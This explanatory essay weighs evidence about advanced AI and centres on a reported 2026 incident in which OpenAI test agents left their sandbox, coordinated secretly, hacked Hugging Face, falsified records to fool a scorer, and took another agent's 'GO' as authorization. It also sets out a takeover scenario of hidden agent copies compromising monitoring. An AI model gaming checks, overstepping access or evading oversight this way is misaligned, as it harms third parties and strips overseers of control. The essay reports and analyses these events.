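Much of the unevenness comes from training, because software can check a program or a calculation but not advice about an errand. Businesses also pay well for help with programming, which gives AI developers another reason to work on it.

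A system's worst abilities are therefore a poor guide to its best, and it needs only the relevant abilities to do harm. In the Hugging Face attack, for example, the agents broke into a well-defended company for a foolish reason. They kept going for days to get past a check on their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test did not include that check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

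An AI system's mistakes can protect people by spoiling a long plan, exposing the system, or leading it to abandon an attack. But a mistake could also start an attack, for example if an agent misreads its permissions.

### Evidence and probability

Bayes' rule, used earlier to sort spam, can show how much a mistake should change someone's opinion. Suppose that a person thinks there is a 20% chance that superintelligence is near, meaning within ten years, and then sees a chatbot make a silly error. They believe they would see such an error with probability 0.90 if superintelligence were near and 0.95 if it were not. The new estimate is:

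(0.20 × 0.90) / (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95) = 0.18 / 0.94, or about 19%

The error barely changes the estimate because the person expected to see one either way. Suppose they instead watch an agent do several hours of competent work without supervision. They give this a probability of 0.6 if superintelligence is near and 0.2 if it is not. The estimate rises to 0.12 / 0.28, or about 43%.

| What the person sees | Probability if superintelligence is near | Probability if it is not | New estimate |
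|---|---|---|---|
| A silly error | 0.90 | 0.95 | 19% |
| Hours of competent unsupervised work | 0.6 | 0.2 | 43% |
| Both, if they are independent | 0.54 | 0.19 | 42% |

These inputs are all invented, and readers can substitute their own. Only the ratio between the two probabilities affects how far the estimate moves. Someone who thinks agents would do hours of competent work almost as often even if superintelligence were far away might replace 0.2 with 0.5, which would raise the estimate only to 23%. Yann LeCun, who expects language models to fall short however well they write software, would presumably choose similar numbers.

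Repeated errors can also mislead. Ten independent silly errors would lower the estimate from 20% to about 13%, but ten videos of voice mode failing at the same kind of question are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten. A person who uses only a free chatbot may see many errors and never see an agent work unsupervised for hours, so their estimate will stay near 19% however much the best agents improve.

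### "It talks like a person, so it has a mind and wants things"

The opposite mistake is to treat human-sounding language as proof of human desires. In February 2023, a Microsoft chatbot told a technology journalist, "You're married, but you love me." Chatbots are trained on human writing that includes a vast number of declarations of love, and they can produce one when a conversation leads that way, so the sentence is not evidence that the chatbot wanted the journalist to leave his wife.

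People who use chatbots designed for companionship are more likely to think AI has a mind. *Digital Companionship* (2025) compared users of ChatGPT with users of Replika, an app that provides an artificial friend or partner. It found that 27.7% of Replika users thought AI was already sentient, meaning able to feel, compared with 8.9% of ChatGPT users. Among ChatGPT users, 32.7% thought AI would never be sentient, about twice the share among Replika users. Talking to a companion chatbot may encourage the belief that AI is sentient, but people who already believe it may be more likely to want an artificial friend.

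Both groups were using software built on language models, so the people or the way the companies designed the products must account for much of the difference. Because developers can train the same model to chat warmly or write like a manual, its tone is weak evidence about whether it feels anything.

The argument about superintelligence does not depend on feelings, so a system without them is not necessarily safe. An agent that does not converse could still try to get around a restriction that kept it from getting a high score.

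Accounts of the Hugging Face attack show how easily people merge the two ideas. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel called the agents successive "civilizations" and wrote that they were "giddy with excitement" and "sacrificed themselves". Haldar, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Hack*, agrees with the neuroscientist Anil Seth that such language makes the agents sound too human, and prefers the dry style of an air-crash report. Dooms, a professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, also criticized Patel's description.

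The agents' written reasoning contains phrases such as "Wow crucial", which would express excitement if a person wrote them. In a language model, they may only reflect the style of its training text. The reasoning is still useful evidence of what an agent will do next, whether or not the agent feels anything. OpenAI found that software monitoring this text would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

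### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a benchmark that measures how well AI can turn software flaws into working attacks. The agents were supposed to stay off the internet and, in most cases, work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that they found ways to exchange messages, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. They ran code on dozens of its servers and obtained some private data. They also gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

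OpenAI invited METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, to investigate the agents' behaviour. Their three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). One of them, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary post with the same title that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorized message board and about 700 joined the attack. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week.

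The agents were trying to cheat on the test, and outsiders at first assumed that they had broken into Hugging Face to steal the answers. Greenblatt and his colleagues found that within hours the agents had already worked out how to get the answers, but wrongly expected the automatic scorer to reject answers obtained by cheating. The most common reason for joining the attack was to learn how the scorer worked and trick it. Some agents experimented with falsifying the records of what they had done, aiming to fool the scorer. They only rarely appeared to be trying to deceive people.

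Many of the tasks may have been impossible. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board during the attack. The agents rarely gave up on them, and some tried increasingly risky methods.

Some agents refused to take part, and one wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical". Another stopped because it had no permission to attack a real company, but continued when a different agent posted "GO". It treated the message as authorization, although no person had given any. Fortune (2026) quotes Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's report, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and behaved somewhat cautiously.

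A ChatGPT user would have been very unlikely to see anything like this, because OpenAI ran the tests without the safeguards it gives customers. It later found that the software and instructions around the public ChatGPT could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding computer systems during the same test. This is reassuring about the product, but it also means that people can learn little about the underlying model by using ChatGPT.

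### How the public found out

Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI began investigating three days later because of an internal alert, and announced its involvement on 21 July (OpenAI, 2026). *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) reports that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so.

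OpenAI failed to act on several earlier warnings, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In late May, a team there saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet, but the people who handled a related security incident in July did not know how significant this was. The public found out because the agents attacked another company, which had its own reasons to report the attack. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, outsiders might have learned much less.

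Even experts could only guess at some of the facts. Schneier (2026), in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle*, wrote that the unreleased model was "almost certainly GPT-6", but OpenAI later said that Astra was not involved, as Dubach notes in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*. The outside investigators depended on records that OpenAI supplied, nearly all from a single week, and did not assess OpenAI's security or check the claims in its own report. METR has since called for deeper independent investigations into whether particular training runs caused such behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*).

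Other cases followed. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organizations during misconfigured tests. In September, OpenAI reported that its agents had probed US government websites over the summer. Before these incidents, loss of control was mostly an argument about future systems, supported by staged experiments. Now people could read about real companies that had been attacked. The Associated Press called the Hugging Face attack a "told-you-so moment" for researchers who had warned of an existential threat. By October, the Los Angeles Times was describing AI escaping human control as a risk that had once been science fiction but was now a "more pressing concern."

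### Early evidence of loss of control

The attack resembles several steps in the argument that superintelligence is dangerous. OpenAI wanted to measure hacking ability, but the agents pursued a high score by any available means. Some stopped working on their own tasks and collected access and credentials because these might help the group. This is a simple form of instrumental convergence, and no one had designed an experiment to produce it. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" and concluded that it was as much a failure of alignment as of security, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

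Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, goes further in a personal essay, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. She compares the attack with the cheating that researchers knew about six months earlier, which typically involved a single agent altering a test or finding an answer file. She writes that the attack feels "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". By early 2027, she expects agents to be able to keep a hidden group of copies running inside an AI company. Such a group could then compromise the company's monitoring, recruit newer models and gradually take control of the company's research.

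Cotra's 50% is an impression, since nobody can measure the distance to a takeover. Each later step in her scenario also requires people to keep handing over work without noticing what has happened. A reader who replied to the essay listed possible ways for AI to seize power and doubted that most would be available within six months. Another suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete a task. That may be correct, but it does little to weaken her case, because the argument about superintelligence is also about systems that do this.

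### Ordinary failures of testing and security

In *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?*, Newport argues that nothing fundamentally surprising happened and that the cause was OpenAI's carelessness. OpenAI took models without the usual safeguards, connected them to hacking tools and told them to hack. The models produced an odd plan, as language models often do, and the software carried it out. Newport cites a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had used aggressive training methods to catch up with Anthropic, despite warnings that this could lead to a "breakaway hacking incident".

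In AI Now Institute's *What Really Happened When OpenAI Bots Escaped a Cybersecurity Test*, former OpenAI safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf says basic engineering could have prevented the attack. She thinks talk of autonomous machines helps OpenAI avoid responsibility and makes its products look powerful. Lawfare similarly points out that OpenAI's first disclosure did not present the failure as negligence. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) uses "normal accident", sociologist Charles Perrow's term for failures that should be expected in complex systems whose parts are closely connected.

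OpenAI's August report supports much of this criticism. The company admitted that it had not run its usual monitors on these tests and had handled early warnings badly. That admission also makes it harder to claim that OpenAI used the story of rogue agents to escape all blame.

Some of what the August reports describe does not fit Newport's account, which he wrote before they came out. An instruction to hack explains why the agents attacked software, but not why agents in separate tests organized themselves into teams or tried to falsify records. But the reports also count against the most alarming interpretation, because the agents got in one another's way, made little effort to hide from people and left a long written record of what they were doing.

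The two readings are largely compatible. Training gave the models a tendency to cheat, and weak security let them act on it. The readings differ over what would have happened with better engineering. Khlaaf expects sound isolation to prevent such attacks, while Cotra worries that later agents will be able to defeat the monitoring meant to catch them.

The probability example shows why people can agree on the facts and still react differently. If someone thinks a careless company would probably have suffered such an attack even if the argument about superintelligence were wrong, the attack should change their view only a little. It should greatly change the view of someone who thought isolated agents were very unlikely to organize an attack on their own.

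On 20 September, after OpenAI had begun strengthening its isolation and monitoring, an agent in a training run got around its internet restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped the run. The recurrence suggests the problem is harder to fix than Khlaaf's description implies, although OpenAI was still rebuilding its controls at the time.
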